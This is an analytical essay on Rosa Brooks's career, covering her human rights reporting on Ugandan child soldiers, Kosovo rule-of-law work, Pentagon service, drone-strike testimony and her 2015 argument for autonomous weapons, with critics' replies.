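# The career of Rosa Brooks, from human rights law to the Pentagon and Georgetown

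## Legal education, human rights work and the State Department, to 2009

Rosa Brooks is an American law professor at Georgetown University who writes about war, human rights and policing, and has worked inside the institutions she studies. She advised the State Department in 1999 and 2000, served in the Pentagon from 2009 to 2011, and patrolled Washington, D.C., as a reserve police officer from 2016 to 2020. Reserve officers are unpaid and part-time, but the city swears in, arms and trains them like full-time officers. Before 2009, much of her work dealt with how law can again restrain violence in places where it has stopped doing so.

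### Harvard, Oxford and Yale

Brooks studied history and literature at Harvard, graduating in 1991, then studied social anthropology at Oxford on a Marshall scholarship, which pays for Americans to study in Britain. The Hoover Institution's *Oral history interview with Rosa Brooks* (2025) gives her Oxford degree as an M.Phil., but the CV that Brooks (2014) wrote for Georgetown lists an M.St., dated 1993. The CV is probably right, since the author's note to a 2003 law review article matches it.

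Brooks received a law degree from Yale in 1996. As a law student she spent a semester in South Africa while apartheid was ending, and she later recalled on PBS that she wrote a third-year thesis about the South African police. The new government was trying to turn a force that had helped oppress most of the population into one that served it. The thesis seems never to have been published, because her CV lists nothing on the subject.

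### Human Rights Watch and the children of northern Uganda

From 1995 to 2001 Brooks worked as a consultant for Human Rights Watch, which investigates abuses by governments and armed groups. For two of those years she was also associate director and then acting director of the Schell Center, Yale Law School's human rights program. Her CV credits her with six Human Rights Watch reports, most of them about children or people in custody. Their subjects include immigration detention in the United States, children in Jamaican government detention, beatings in Kenyan schools and the death penalty for offenders with intellectual disabilities.

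For the sixth, Brooks, who then published under her birth name, Rosa Ehrenreich, went to Uganda in late May and early June of 1997 with Yodon Thonden, a lawyer on the organization's staff. They interviewed about thirty children who had escaped from the Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group that fought the Ugandan government from bases in Sudan. Human Rights Watch (1997) released the 137-page report that September.

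Ehrenreich (1997) described in *The Scars of Death* how the rebels recruited children. They raided villages, tied the children to one another and marched them toward Sudan carrying loot, killing any who could not keep up. They made the other captives kill children who tried to escape. A sixteen-year-old girl told the interviewers that she had been forced at gunpoint to help beat a boy from her own village to death. In battle, the commanders stayed at the back and beat children who would not run forward. Most estimates were that three to five thousand children had escaped over the previous two years, and UNICEF thought that as many were still captive.

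The report judged the rebels chiefly by the law of war, the rules on how armed conflict may be fought, because human rights treaties bind states and the Lord's Resistance Army was not a state. It relied mainly on Common Article 3 of the 1949 Geneva Conventions, which sets minimum rules for every party to an internal conflict and forbids them to murder, torture or take hostage anyone who takes no active part in the fighting.

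A year later, in *The Stories We Must Tell*, Ehrenreich (1998) wrote about the same trip again, with less certainty. Ugandans had offered her five kinds of explanation for the war, and none satisfied her. Many thought the rebels were mad, but she objected that hundreds of people do not act together without reasons that seem good to them. Anthropologists had a richer account, in which the rebels were purging their own people, the Acholi, of witches. Government officials called the rebel leader, Joseph Kony, a Sudanese mercenary. Others blamed ethnicity or a geopolitical conspiracy. The anthropological account troubled her most, because making such killing intelligible may begin to make it sound acceptable. She argued that the children's testimony obliges a listener to treat some wrongs as absolute, however many explanations of the war there are. More than twenty years later she told Fresh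 Air, in *To Understand Police Reform, Law Professor Volunteered To Join The Force*, that the stories people use to justify violence had interested her throughout her career.

### The State Department and Kosovo

Brooks worked in the State Department's Bureau of Democracy, Human Rights and Labor from 1999 to 2000, concentrating on Kosovo, Nigeria and Sierra Leone. She was Senior Advisor to the Assistant Secretary, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' profile *Rosa Brooks*. The Assistant Secretary was Harold Hongju Koh, a Yale law professor and former director of the Schell Center, who held the office from November 1998 to January 2001 (Office of the Historian, *Harold Hongju Koh*). Koh described the job to Harvard Law School as advancing freedom by "reporting, persuasion, criticism, and advocacy", and each year he presented Congress with the department's survey of human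 rights around the world.

Kosovo influenced her scholarship the most. During field research there in 1999 and 2000, she saw firsthand a United Nations mission trying to set up a legal system from nothing. *The New Imperialism* (Brooks 2003), her main published account, is mostly about courts. Its passage on feuding relies on other scholars' studies of nineteenth-century Albania, although introductions to Brooks sometimes mention research on blood feuds in Kosovo.

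Serbia had ended Kosovo's autonomy in 1989 and pushed ethnic Albanians, the large majority, out of most public jobs. When NATO began bombing Serbian forces in March 1999, every judge and police officer in the province was a Serb, and after the war most Serbs fled. The UN mission, UNMIK, therefore had to govern 1.8 million people without working courts, prisons or police. Its first regulation kept the law that had applied just before the bombing, wherever that law met international human rights standards. Albanians saw this as Serb law, and nearly all of the fifty-five judges and prosecutors UNMIK had sworn in refused to apply it. After six months the mission gave in and restored the law of March 1989. This older code dated from Communist times and, on paper, protected human rights less well than the newer law, but the judges objected to who had made the newer law and how Serbian officials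 had used it.

Detention went worse. Soldiers and UN police began arresting people as soon as they arrived, but in many areas the courts held no proceedings for more than eight months. Several hundred suspects were held in makeshift jails, many without charge. Holding them broke the standards that UNMIK had just written into Kosovo's law, but releasing them would free people accused of war crimes. UNMIK then issued a regulation allowing a year of pretrial detention for serious crimes. Kosovars had known law as a tool of Serbian rule, and Brooks thought the mission had taught them to see UN law the same way.

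Her general claim was about efforts to promote the rule of law, on which governments had spent billions of dollars since 1990. She defined the rule of law as working institutions with enforceable rules, together with a widely shared belief that formal law is the right way to settle certain disputes. Donors paid for the institutions and assumed that the belief would follow. Brooks argued that a new statute changes behavior mainly where people already hold the belief, and that nobody knew how to instill it in a society that lacked it. She also denied that law and order reliably go together. Ranchers in Shasta County, California, dealt with straying cattle peacefully while knowing hardly any of the relevant law, whereas the Nazi regime used Germany's extensive laws to organize mass murder.

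Some people also benefit from disorder. The Kosova Liberation Army, the Albanian guerrilla force that had worked with NATO during the war, lost political influence after the fighting stopped, and many of its members turned to organized crime. They would have lost money and power if the courts had functioned.

The mission's shortage of resources could also explain much of the Kosovo evidence for Brooks's argument. Most judges did not have copies of the statutes until the summer of 2000, and it took a $2 million grant from Brooks's own bureau to fix part of the problem. Brooks concedes that NATO and UNMIK could do only what their member states would pay for, and that faster policing and more jobs might have won people over. The fight over Serb law is better evidence for her view, because more money would not have settled it.

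### *Can Might Make Rights?*

Brooks wrote that article at the University of Virginia, where she was an associate professor from 2001 to 2006 and, according to the Federalist Society, taught human rights, constitutional and criminal law. The article ended with more questions than remedies. She proposed remedies in a book with two other law professors, Jane Stromseth and David Wippman. The three interviewed officials, aid workers and civic leaders for it in Kosovo, Bosnia, East Timor, Sierra Leone, Iraq and elsewhere.

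*Can Might Make Rights?* (Stromseth, Wippman and Brooks, 2006) kept the diagnosis of 2003 that outsiders who intervene by force tend to treat the rule of law as a set of parts to install, such as a constitution, courthouses and training for judges. The parts fail because they depend on one another and on people choosing courts over violence. The book recommends a "synergistic approach", in which interveners begin with the ends they want, such as physical safety and fair trials, and ask which institutions could serve those ends, including local ones that outsiders may not recognize as legal. Interveners should also build police, courts and prisons in step because, as the jails of Kosovo showed, police who arrest people faster than judges can hear their cases create a new abuse.

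Security comes first in this scheme because nothing else works without it. It is followed by reform of the justice system, some reckoning with past atrocities and the slow work of building public trust in law, with local people in charge of as much as possible. Stromseth later reused parts of the book in *Post-Conflict Rule of Law Building* to argue for the same many-layered effort.

PopMatters, an online culture magazine, found the book "a bit wonkish" but essential reading for anyone following Iraq. The obvious problem with the program is that it asks for more troops, money and patience from the same governments that, by Brooks's own account, had under-resourced the mission in Kosovo. Stromseth, Wippman and Brooks raise an older objection in the title of their introduction, "a new imperialism?", which is that a foreign army may be the wrong teacher of respect for law. They did not claim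 to have resolved either problem. "This is not an optimistic book," they write in their conclusion, where they describe the work of interveners as a constant juggling act.

From mid-2005 until she went to the Pentagon in the spring of 2009, Brooks wrote a weekly opinion column for the *Los Angeles Times* on foreign policy and American politics. *International Law Expert Brooks from UVA to Georgetown* (Leiter Reports, April 2006) announced her move to Georgetown, which began with a period of leave at the Open Society Institute, a New York foundation.

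### One killing under two bodies of law

Her academic writing had meanwhile turned toward the law of war. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States declared itself at war with al-Qaeda, a group with no territory of its own and members in many countries. Brooks's 2004 article *War Everywhere* examined how this affected individual rights and the law of armed conflict.

Suppose a government suspects a man of planning bombings for an armed group. He is at home, eating dinner with his two children. He has no weapon within reach, and nothing suggests that an attack is close. The government can fire a missile at the house.

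The law of war applies only in an armed conflict. A fight between a state and a group qualifies if the group is organized and the violence goes well beyond riots or scattered attacks. The first test is then distinction, the duty to attack only fighters and military objects and never civilians as such. A man who plans an organized group's bombings generally counts as a fighter, and soldiers may target him even when he threatens nobody, such as at dinner or asleep, unless he surrenders or wounds have put him out of action. A man who only gives the group money is a civilian, and a strike against him is illegal. Soldiers may target a farmer who occasionally picks up a rifle for the group only while he is taking part in the hostilities. In cases of doubt, they must presume that a person is a civilian.

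This test can produce terrible results. A fourteen-year-old whom the Lord's Resistance Army forced to carry a gun toward government lines was the victim of a grave crime, but on the usual reading he was also a fighter whom government soldiers could lawfully shoot.

Because of the two children at the table, the commander must consider proportionality, the rule against attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military gain. There is no fixed ratio. The commander has to weigh the children's likely deaths against the concrete advantage of killing this man, and lawyers later judge the decision by what the commander could reasonably have expected, whatever the missile did. The strike would be unlawful if the man were a low-ranking member of the group. If he were its chief bomb-maker, many military lawyers would allow it, provided there was no practical way to wait until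 he was alone.

Human rights law, which governs how a state must treat people at all times, starts from the man's right to life. Officials may kill him on purpose only when nothing less will stop an imminent threat to someone's life. His past bombings are grounds for arrest and trial, and his membership of the group does not change that. The missile strike is therefore illegal, and would be even if he were alone in the house and the intelligence about him were perfect. If police come to arrest him and he reaches for a detonator, they may shoot him.

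Human rights law still applies during war, and it forbids arbitrary killing. But the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, advised in 1996 that during armed conflict the law of war determines which killings are arbitrary. Whether the man at the table may lawfully be killed therefore depends largely on whether he is inside an armed conflict. Nobody disputes that he is if he is on a battlefield, but lawyers disagree sharply if he lives in a country at peace, a thousand miles from the nearest fighting. The United States has held that its conflict with al-Qaeda can extend to the group's members across borders, while many human rights lawyers would confine the law of war to places with sustained fighting.

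## Pentagon service from 2009 to 2011 and what Brooks wrote about war afterward

In April 2009 Brooks took leave from Georgetown to work for a government that was relying on the broad reading of the law of war. She served until July 2011 as Counselor to Michèle Flournoy, the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy. The under secretary is the defense secretary's main adviser on policy and supervises the offices that handle war plans, alliances and the regions of the world. The counselor is a political appointee who advises the under secretary and takes on projects that involve several of those offices. Brooks (2012), in *Confessions of a Strategic Communicator*, recalled that nobody, including her, quite knew what she should be doing. The department assigned her to work on communications policy because she had written a newspaper column.

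The introduction to the KCRW radio interview *How war and peace became just war* describes Brooks as one of the Pentagon's highest-ranking civilians. That description is generous because, although she had access to senior people, her own staff was small.

### Strategic communication and the rule of law office

Flournoy put Brooks in charge of a team for what the Pentagon called global strategic engagement. According to MountainRunner's *Elevating public diplomacy and strategic communication as national security priorities*, the team's job was to help policy offices plan their outreach, coordinate those plans across the department and approach members of Congress on particular issues.

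Brooks disliked the term "strategic communication," which came from corporate public relations. In July 2011, a few weeks after leaving the Pentagon, she told a House subcommittee that no one really knew what it was supposed to mean. She wanted it to mean that officials consider how foreigners will perceive an action while they are still deciding on it. Brooks (2011), in *Evolution of Strategic Communication and Information Operations Since 9/11*, gave an example of officials failing to do this. The Obama administration had dropped a plan to base missile defenses in Poland, and announced the change around the seventieth anniversary of the Soviet invasion of that country. Officials meant to say that a newer system would protect Poland better, but many Poles took the announcement to mean that the United States was abandoning them. Brooks thought better press statements would not have been enough,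 because the administration had also consulted and listened too little.

In 2010 Brooks headed a department-wide review of the subject, and its conclusions led Robert Gates, the defense secretary, to order reforms in a memo of January 25, 2011. The memo also covered information operations, the military's use of information to interfere with an enemy's decisions. Michael Clauser, a former House staff member who had worked on these issues, analyzed the memo paragraph by paragraph. The old definition of information operations had listed five specialties, such as electronic warfare and military deception, and officials spent their time arguing over who owned which. Clauser preferred the new definition, which described a common purpose. Gates also moved responsibility for the field from the under secretary for intelligence to Flournoy, and asked for a standard way of budgeting for it. But Clauser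 did not credit Gates with starting the review, because Congress had forced the issue by demanding a report, and he feared that the changes came too late to matter in Afghanistan. Brooks partly agreed, telling the subcommittee that she had not always been grateful for its attention as an official, but that she was as a citizen.

The reform took hold slowly. GAO's *DOD Strategic Communication* (2012), a report to Congress, found that sixteen months after the memo, the instruction meant to carry it out was still a draft. Official documents still defined strategic communication in conflicting ways, and staff did not apply the process consistently. That December the Pentagon's press spokesman, George Little, told commanders in a memo that his office would stop using the term because it was confusing. *USA Today* reported that the Pentagon was banishing it. Brooks replied that Little could speak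 only for public affairs and that his memo changed nothing outside his own staff. She was probably right about his authority, but almost two years after Gates's order, the department's own spokesman still regarded strategic communication as a confusing name for press work, the misunderstanding the reform was supposed to end.

When a member of Congress asked for an example of success, Brooks cited the response to civilian deaths in Afghanistan. In the transcript, the House Armed Services Committee's *Ten Years On* (2011), she recalls that officials used to deny such reports or claim that the dead were all "bad guys", but had learned to begin by saying they were sorry. She described this as an improvement across the government and did not claim credit for it.

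Brooks also founded the Pentagon's Office for Rule of Law and International Humanitarian Policy. New America, the think tank where she was later a fellow, lists a second title for her as special coordinator for those subjects. The office's achievements are much harder to trace. Her 2011 testimony mentions it in half a sentence, and her official biographies note that she founded it but don't describe its work. She received the Secretary of Defense Medal for Outstanding Public Service when she left, according to the Federalist Society.

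Brooks anticipated her later writing at the House hearing when she said she was frustrated that people asked why the Defense Department was doing the State Department's job. She thought that in a better world the State Department would have the money and capacity to do that job, but that until then the military should use the tools it had to prevent conflicts.

### How the military acquires civilian work

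For about four years after leaving the Pentagon, Brooks wrote a weekly column on war and the military for *Foreign Policy* magazine, explaining the Pentagon to outsiders from an insider's perspective. Her piece on strategic communication is typical. It opens with a joke at her own expense, then explains which kinds of Pentagon documents are binding. In 2016 she published *How Everything Became War and the Military Became Everything*, which combines memoir, history and law. The book draws on her upbringing as the daughter of antiwar protesters and her marriage to an Army officer.

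The book begins with the range of work American soldiers now do, which has included training Afghan judges, building Ebola isolation wards, helping to produce soap operas and patrolling for pirates. Brooks attributes this range to a change in how officials thought about danger after 2001, rather than to ambitious generals. Officials came to believe that a failed state, a computer network or an epidemic could threaten the country as easily as a foreign army, so a great deal of ordinary government work began to look like national security. Congress was willing to pay for national security, and it gave the military far more money and people than the State Department or the foreign aid agency. When the White House needed something done quickly, it turned to the military because the military had the aircraft and the staff.

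The arrangement then reinforces itself. The military gains experience in the new task, while the civilian agency loses both the work and its best argument for a larger budget, so the next task goes to the military as well. David Barno, a retired general, told Brooks that the armed forces had become like a Super Walmart, with everything under one roof. Soldiers end up doing jobs they have little training for, and they have less time to prepare for combat, which only they can do.

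Brooks recounts a telephone call from a White House staff member during the ethnic violence in Kyrgyzstan in 2010. The caller wanted the military to send a surveillance drone there quickly, hoping to discourage a massacre. Brooks explained that she could not just ask a commander for one. The order had to come from the president through the defense secretary, and someone would have to decide which other mission would lose its drone, whose airspace it would cross and what to do about whatever the pictures showed. The caller thought the Pentagon was being obstructive about a single aircraft. Brooks sympathized with both sides. The request seemed trivial to a civilian because the military owned thousands of drones, but officers saw it as an order to begin an operation with no stated purpose.

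### What follows from calling something a war

In the second, legal half of her argument, Brooks says the facts often do not settle whether someone like the bomb planner at his dinner table is inside an armed conflict. The people who wrote the law of war had in mind fighting that anyone could recognize, with armies, fronts, a beginning and an end. A scattered terrorist group or a cyberattack has some features of war and some of crime, so a government can choose which to call it, and that choice determines who may be killed.

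Brooks had been working on this problem since 2004. *War Everywhere*, published that year, argued that the traditional categories did not fit terrorist groups spread across many countries, and looked to human rights law for minimum standards in the meantime. By 2016 she was more doubtful that anyone could restore the old line between war and peace. Human rights groups wanted the government to admit that most counterterrorism was not war and to return to peacetime rules. Brooks thought this underrated the threats and that no government would comply for long. She proposed that lawyers treat war and peace as the ends of a continuum and write rules for the space between them. A state could sometimes use lethal force there, but it would owe the public more evidence, disclosure and independent review than the law of war requires.

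With a middle category between war and peace, a government could still choose among the labels, and it would have a second boundary to dispute. Rules written for that category could also weaken human rights law in countries at peace. The proposal is most persuasive where the new duties apply regardless of the label. If a state must explain every killing outside a battlefield and allow an independent review, it gains less by calling the situation a war.

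Most reviewers accepted Brooks's diagnosis. The *New York Times* reviewer called her a "canny ethnographer" but preferred her Pentagon stories to her larger question, which the reviewer said was hardly new. In *Foreign Affairs*, Lawrence Freedman highlighted how blurred boundaries had drawn the military into work it was badly suited for, such as rebuilding countries after wars. Brooks's answer to that problem was in effect the one she had given the House subcommittee in 2011. *National Review*'s reviewer saw the book as confirming a 1992 warning by Charles Dunlap, an Air Force officer. Dunlap had imagined a military coup in 2012, after politicians had spent years giving soldiers every job the rest of the government could not do. Conservatives liked Brooks's remedy less, to judge by the title of the Washington Free Beacon's *When 'Everything Becomes War,' Call the UN?*.

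### The case of drone strikes

Brooks had already applied the legal argument in detail to targeted killing, a state's planned killing of a particular person who is not in its custody. In April 2013 she testified before a Senate subcommittee about American drone strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia. She began her testimony, *The Constitutional and Counterterrorism Implications of Targeted Killing* (Brooks, 2013), by dismissing several common objections. She said that killing from a distance is as old as the bow, and that drone operators, who watch their targets closely, may be more aware of the suffering they cause than bomber pilots are.

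She also said that drones almost certainly kill civilians at a lower rate than most other common means of warfare. Her figures support this less firmly than she suggests. She cites the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British organization, which counted 344 strikes in Pakistan from 2004 to 2012 and between 474 and 881 probable civilian deaths, or one to three per strike. She also cites a recent UN figure for all airstrikes in Afghanistan, which was as low as one civilian death for every ten strikes. Only the later drone strikes compare well with that rate. New America counted three to nine civilian deaths from 72 drone strikes in 2011. Brooks acknowledged that secrecy made precise numbers impossible.

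Brooks worried most that drones lead officials to use force against people they would otherwise have left alone, because drones put no American pilot at risk, appear to cost less than manned aircraft and promise fewer accidental deaths. The strikes had at first targeted senior al-Qaeda leaders but had moved on to low-ranking militants, some of whom the government identified by their behavior without knowing their names. A military acquaintance described the strikes to her as "a tactic in search of a strategy".

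Brooks contrasted drone strikes against al-Qaeda and its unnamed "associates" with the 2011 war in Libya. In Libya, everyone knew that an armed conflict existed, who the enemy was, where the fighting was and who had authorized it, so using drones raised no new legal questions. None of this was clear in the conflict with al-Qaeda. Outsiders could not check whether someone killed in a strike had been a fighter, because the evidence was secret and the government usually would not acknowledge the strike.

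When critics attacked the law-of-war argument, officials turned to self-defense, which allows a state to use force against an imminent attack. Brooks examined a 2011 Justice Department paper that had leaked to the press. The paper argued that al-Qaeda's leaders were continually plotting, and that the government might not know of every plot and so could never be confident that none was about to happen. It concluded that an operational leader was an imminent threat at all times, even without evidence of any particular plan. Brooks objected that this treats ignorance of a plot as proof of one. It also brings back the law of war's membership test under another name.

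Brooks found the American position on strikes inside other countries similarly circular. The United States would strike inside a country that consented, or one that was "unwilling or unable" to deal with the threat. Since the United States decided what counted as a threat, any government that refused permission counted as unwilling. Brooks asked the senators to imagine other states using this reasoning. In 1976 Chilean agents murdered the exiled dissident Orlando Letelier with a car bomb in Washington. If Chile did the same today, she said, it could call the murder a targeted killing and use the American justification.

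Brooks did not conclude that the strikes were illegal. She thought a lawyer could probably make a plausible case for each of them, and she took this as a sign that the law no longer restrained anyone. After the hearing, she told PBS NewsHour's *Congress Begins to Weigh In On Drone Strikes Policy* (2013) that "just trust us" was not good enough, even though she knew and respected many of the officials.

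Her ten suggestions included repealing the 2001 law authorizing force against those responsible for September 11. She also discussed having a court review strikes. Judges could approve the names of targets in advance, but then they would be authorizing military force. She thought it would be easier to let people sue for damages after an unlawful strike, with part of the case heard in private. Israel's Supreme Court had ruled in 2006 that judges could review targeted killings, so she saw no inherent reason why American courts could not.

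### The Stimson Center task force

Soon afterward Brooks became co-chair of a task force on drone policy at the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, with General John Abizaid, who had commanded American forces in the Middle East. The ten members also included a former general counsel of the CIA and a former deputy director of its Counterterrorism Center. Citations date their report to either 2014 or 2015 because it had two editions. *Report of the Stimson Center Task Force on Drone Policy* (Bellinger, 2014), an announcement by a member, gives the release date as June 26, 2014. The Stimson Center (2015) issued the second edition the following April.

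The Stimson Center's *Recommendations and Report of the Task Force on US Drone Policy* (2014) disputes claims by both critics and supporters of drone strikes. Fewer than one percent of the Pentagon's 8,000 or so drones carried weapons at any given time, and the task force members did not believe that the strikes killed disproportionate numbers of civilians. But they thought that without drones the United States would probably never have adopted its policy of killing individuals across borders. As far as they could tell, nobody in the executive branch had seriously weighed the policy's benefits against its drawbacks. Extremist groups had grown in the region despite the strikes, and the strikes could anger whole communities and draw the United States into wider wars.

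The task force's legal finding was close to Brooks's. It rejected the claim that the killings were illegal, but added that it would be difficult to call the killings consistent with the basic principles of the rule of law. Brooks had ended her Senate testimony by describing a government that claims the power to kill anyone, anywhere, on secret criteria and through a secret process. The task force's report, which two former senior CIA officials backed, contains nearly the same description.

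The task force made eight recommendations:

- The government should carry out a rigorous review of the costs and benefits of lethal strikes.
- It should acknowledge strikes afterward, publish the number of dead and the identities of any civilians among them, and explain the legal basis.
- The military should take over general responsibility for strikes from the CIA.
- The president should appoint an independent commission to review the policy, though not to approve strikes in advance.
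- The United States should promote international norms for lethal force outside traditional battlefields.
- Agencies should agree on a research strategy for drone technology and study its legal and ethical implications.
- The government should revise its rules on drone exports and civil aviation.
- The aviation authorities should speed up the admission of civilian drones to American airspace.

This list omits the boldest ideas in Brooks's testimony. The members left the scope of the 2001 law aside, and instead of a court they asked for "impartial accountability mechanisms" to investigate credible claims of error. People with such careers may have been able to agree only by leaving those ideas out, and their agreement was what impressed readers. Friedersdorf (2014), in *Gen. Abizaid-Led Panel Sounds Alarm on U.S. Drones*, stressed that the criticism came from the highest levels of the national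 security establishment. A writer at Just Security, a law and policy site, welcomed it for the same reason, connected it with complaints human rights groups had been making for years, and asked for more detail on four points.

Brooks explained the strategic objection in an NPR interview carried by WRVO (2014), saying that the roots of the problem were political and that killing people one by one could make it worse. In July 2016, President Obama ordered the government to publish yearly figures on strikes and civilian deaths outside war zones, which met part of the second recommendation. President Trump revoked that requirement in 2019.

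The task force also left autonomous weapons for a possible later report and asked only that the government begin to study them. Once activated, these weapons select and attack targets without further human action.

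## From the law of war to a defense of autonomous weapons

Brooks had raised the subject in public a year before the task force set it aside. In June 2013, two months after her Senate testimony on drones, she spoke at the annual conference of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank that Flournoy had co-founded. The journalist Thomas Ricks summarized her remarks in *What is a weapon?* for *Foreign Policy*. She asked whether a line of code is a weapon, and pointed out that code can kill people. She also said that officials should notice which legal framework they apply to an event, because a government that sees a terrorist attack as a crime will respond differently from one that sees it as an act of war. In her view, the American habit of choosing the framework of war had made it too easy to use force. "Because we can lawfully do almost anything, we do almost everything,"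 she said, and she warned that other countries might do the same.

She then compared drones to driverless cars, which she said had turned out to drive better than people because human attention is limited. She asked whether drones might also make fewer mistakes. The armed drones of 2013 had remote pilots, so her question was about future weapons that would choose their own targets. CNAS's *Rosa's Dystopia* (2013), a reply published the following week, reports that she also asked how anyone could morally justify not using such drones if they judged better than people when to kill.

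### The 2015 column

Brooks made the full case two years later in Foreign Policy's *In Defense of Killer Robots* (2015). She was responding to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of advocacy groups that had sought a ban on autonomous weapons since April 2013, before any army had them. She reduced the coalition's argument to two objections, that machines might be unable to tell civilians from combatants and that letting them decide who dies "crosses a fundamental moral line" and endangers human dignity.

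Amelie Theussen, in *In Defense of Killer Robots*, a summary for the University of Southern Denmark's Center for War Studies that borrows the column's title, quotes the main steps of Brooks's answer. With one missing step filled in, the fifth, the argument runs like this:

1. The law of war limits whom soldiers may attack and how much civilian harm they may cause.
2. People apply these limits badly in combat, because they panic, overlook important details and take in only a fraction of the available information.
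3. Computers can process huge amounts of information and apply rules to it quickly, without panicking.
4. Computers will therefore obey the law of war far better than people do.
5. Anyone who can choose between two ways of attacking ought to choose the one that obeys the law better.
6. So if computers do turn out to obey it better, there may be a legal and ethical duty to use them instead of soldiers.

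In step 4, Brooks predicted without qualification that computers "will be far better than human beings". She was more careful in step 6, which she made conditional ("if it turns out, as it may") and where she put the duty itself as a question. She also acknowledged that even the most advanced weapons of 2015 needed a human in the loop. A reader can find the forecast far too optimistic and still agree that an army ought to use a weapon that complies better with the law if it has one.

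The duty has some basis in existing law. As *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes, an attacker must take feasible precautions as well as respect distinction and proportionality. One of those precautions is to choose, from the weapons available, the one that will harm civilians least. But this rule binds a commander who already has both an autonomous weapon and a squad of soldiers to send. It is not usually read as obliging a government to build autonomous weapons, and the Campaign wanted to stop governments from building them.

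### Telling civilians from fighters

Human Rights Watch, Brooks's former employer, had already rejected the forecast in *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic. *Losing Humanity* cited predictions that fully autonomous weapons could exist within twenty to thirty years, and argued that they would violate the law of war and remove human checks on the killing of civilians.

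The principle of distinction is hard to apply to a farmer who sometimes picks up a rifle for an armed group. A camera can detect the rifle, but the legal test is whether he is taking part in the fighting at that moment. He might be walking to an ambush, going home from one or guarding his goats, and the difference lies mostly in what he intends.

Proportionality, which has no fixed ratio, may be harder still. According to a 2016 article in The Conversation, republished by the Harvard clinic, nobody could program a machine in advance for every situation a commander might meet, and weighing such cases takes experience and moral judgment. The point about programming has since lost force, because engineers now train systems on examples and no longer need to write a rule for each case. That makes a machine more flexible, but it also makes it harder for a military lawyer to predict what the machine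 will do in an unfamiliar village.

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has a good reply about distinction, which Reason's *Killer Robots* reports. A machine does not need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when a target's status is unclear. A soldier who waits to see whether the farmer raises his rifle may be killed. The law already requires soldiers to presume that a person is a civilian when in doubt, but soldiers risk much more than machines do by obeying it. Arkin's argument does not require the machine to understand the farmer. It is weaker when other people are in danger, since holding fire does not help a patrol that the farmer is about to shoot at.

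The law does not demand perfection either. Even the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scholars who campaign against these weapons, concedes in *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict* that distinction cannot require flawless machines when people are not flawless either. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller (2023) goes further in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*. He observes that nearly every critique of the weapons comes down to the fact that they are not human, and objects that critics compare the machine with a soldier who sees clearly, reasons calmly and reliably follows the law, when real soldiers are often frightened, biased and exhausted.

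This supports Brooks's second step better than anything in her own column. But evidence that soldiers do badly only lowers the standard a machine has to meet, without showing that any machine meets it. A system that doesn't panic can still mistake a camera tripod for a rocket launcher.

The column's choice between killer robots and "killer humans" leaves out a third option, a person assisted by software. In 2024, an Israeli strike in Gaza killed seven aid workers from World Central Kitchen. An analysis from the Modern War Institute, a research center at West Point, concludes that the people who ordered the strike seem to have misjudged whether the aid workers were armed. It suggests that the Pentagon's software for finding weapons, vehicles and people in video might have indicated that there were no weapons. This supports Brooks's case, because the software might have been more accurate than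 the people were. But the software is designed to direct an operator's attention, and the operator still judges what is a threat. If a person with such a tool makes fewer wrongful attacks than either a person or a machine alone, the fifth step of Brooks's argument supports using the two together rather than an autonomous weapon.

Brooks's comparison with cars is also imperfect because she predicts that autonomous weapons will obey the law, whereas the appeal of driverless cars is that fewer people get hurt. CNA (2018), a research organization that works for the US Navy, looked at crashes involving self-driving cars and noted that the cars were never at fault. They had strictly followed the rules of the road but failed to predict how badly people drive. CNA concluded that designing weapons to obey the law of war is necessary but will not by itself prevent accidental casualties. Proportionality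 also permits some civilian deaths, so a lawful campaign may still kill a great many civilians.

Crashes are also much easier to count than wrongful attacks. Police and insurers record crashes, and there are rough estimates of how many miles people drive. Counting wrongful attacks requires establishing who the dead were, and Brooks had told the Senate how hard that was for drone strikes. A government could announce that its machines had passed the test in her sixth step, and outsiders would have no way to check.

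### Who answers for an unlawful death

Human Rights Watch also asked who could be punished when an autonomous weapon kills unlawfully. Criminal law generally requires a guilty mind, which a machine does not have. *Warfare* (2026) answers that a person still decided to use the weapon, and that it may make more sense to blame that person than the weapon.

That is surely right about a commander who sends a machine known to misidentify people into a crowded market. But if a careful commander uses a well-tested machine in suitable conditions and it still kills a family for reasons nobody can reconstruct, quite possibly no one has committed a crime.

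A person's ability to foresee what a weapon will do after launching it depends on the kind of weapon. The political scientist Michael Horowitz distinguishes autonomous munitions from autonomous platforms, such as vehicles, and from whole operational systems. Someone who fires a missile that homes in on enemy radar knows fairly well what it will hit, but far less is foreseeable when a computer plans and runs an operation, so having started it is a weak basis for blaming a person for the result.

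Still, the human record is also poor. A soldier's honest and reasonable mistake is usually not a war crime, so some wrongful deaths already go unpunished. Others never come to light. *Warfare* cites research in which up to 45 percent of soldiers and 60 percent of Marines would not report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. A machine has no motive to protect comrades, and it can keep a log. But the log would help only if investigators could see it, and the government kept secret the evidence that Brooks wanted from the drone program.

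Her 2013 proposal to let people sue for damages after an unlawful drone strike would fit this problem rather well. A civil court can find that a strike was wrongful and order the state to pay without first finding that any individual had a guilty mind. A lawsuit would not satisfy anyone who thinks a killing calls for punishment, but it would give the victim's family a hearing and the government a financial reason to test its machines.

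### Dignity and respect

Better machines would not answer the Campaign's second objection. The philosopher Robert Sparrow defends a version of it in *Robots and Respect*. He argues that soldiers owe a kind of respect even to the enemies they may kill, and that this respect depends on one person recognizing another. When a machine selects the target, nobody recognizes the person who dies in that way. Sparrow admits that the philosophical foundations for calling these weapons evil in themselves are weaker than critics have sometimes claimed, but he concludes that they are strong enough to support a ban.

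Some killing in war already involves very little recognition of the victim. An artillery crew, for example, may never learn who was under the shell. If Brooks's forecast came true, some civilians would die under a ban who would have survived if the machines had been used, and it is hard to see how that would serve their dignity. Sparrow can reply that the number of deaths is not the only thing that matters, since many people oppose torture even when they can imagine it saving lives. The disagreement is then over the unstated fifth step, that obeying the law better is a sufficient reason to prefer one way of killing to another.

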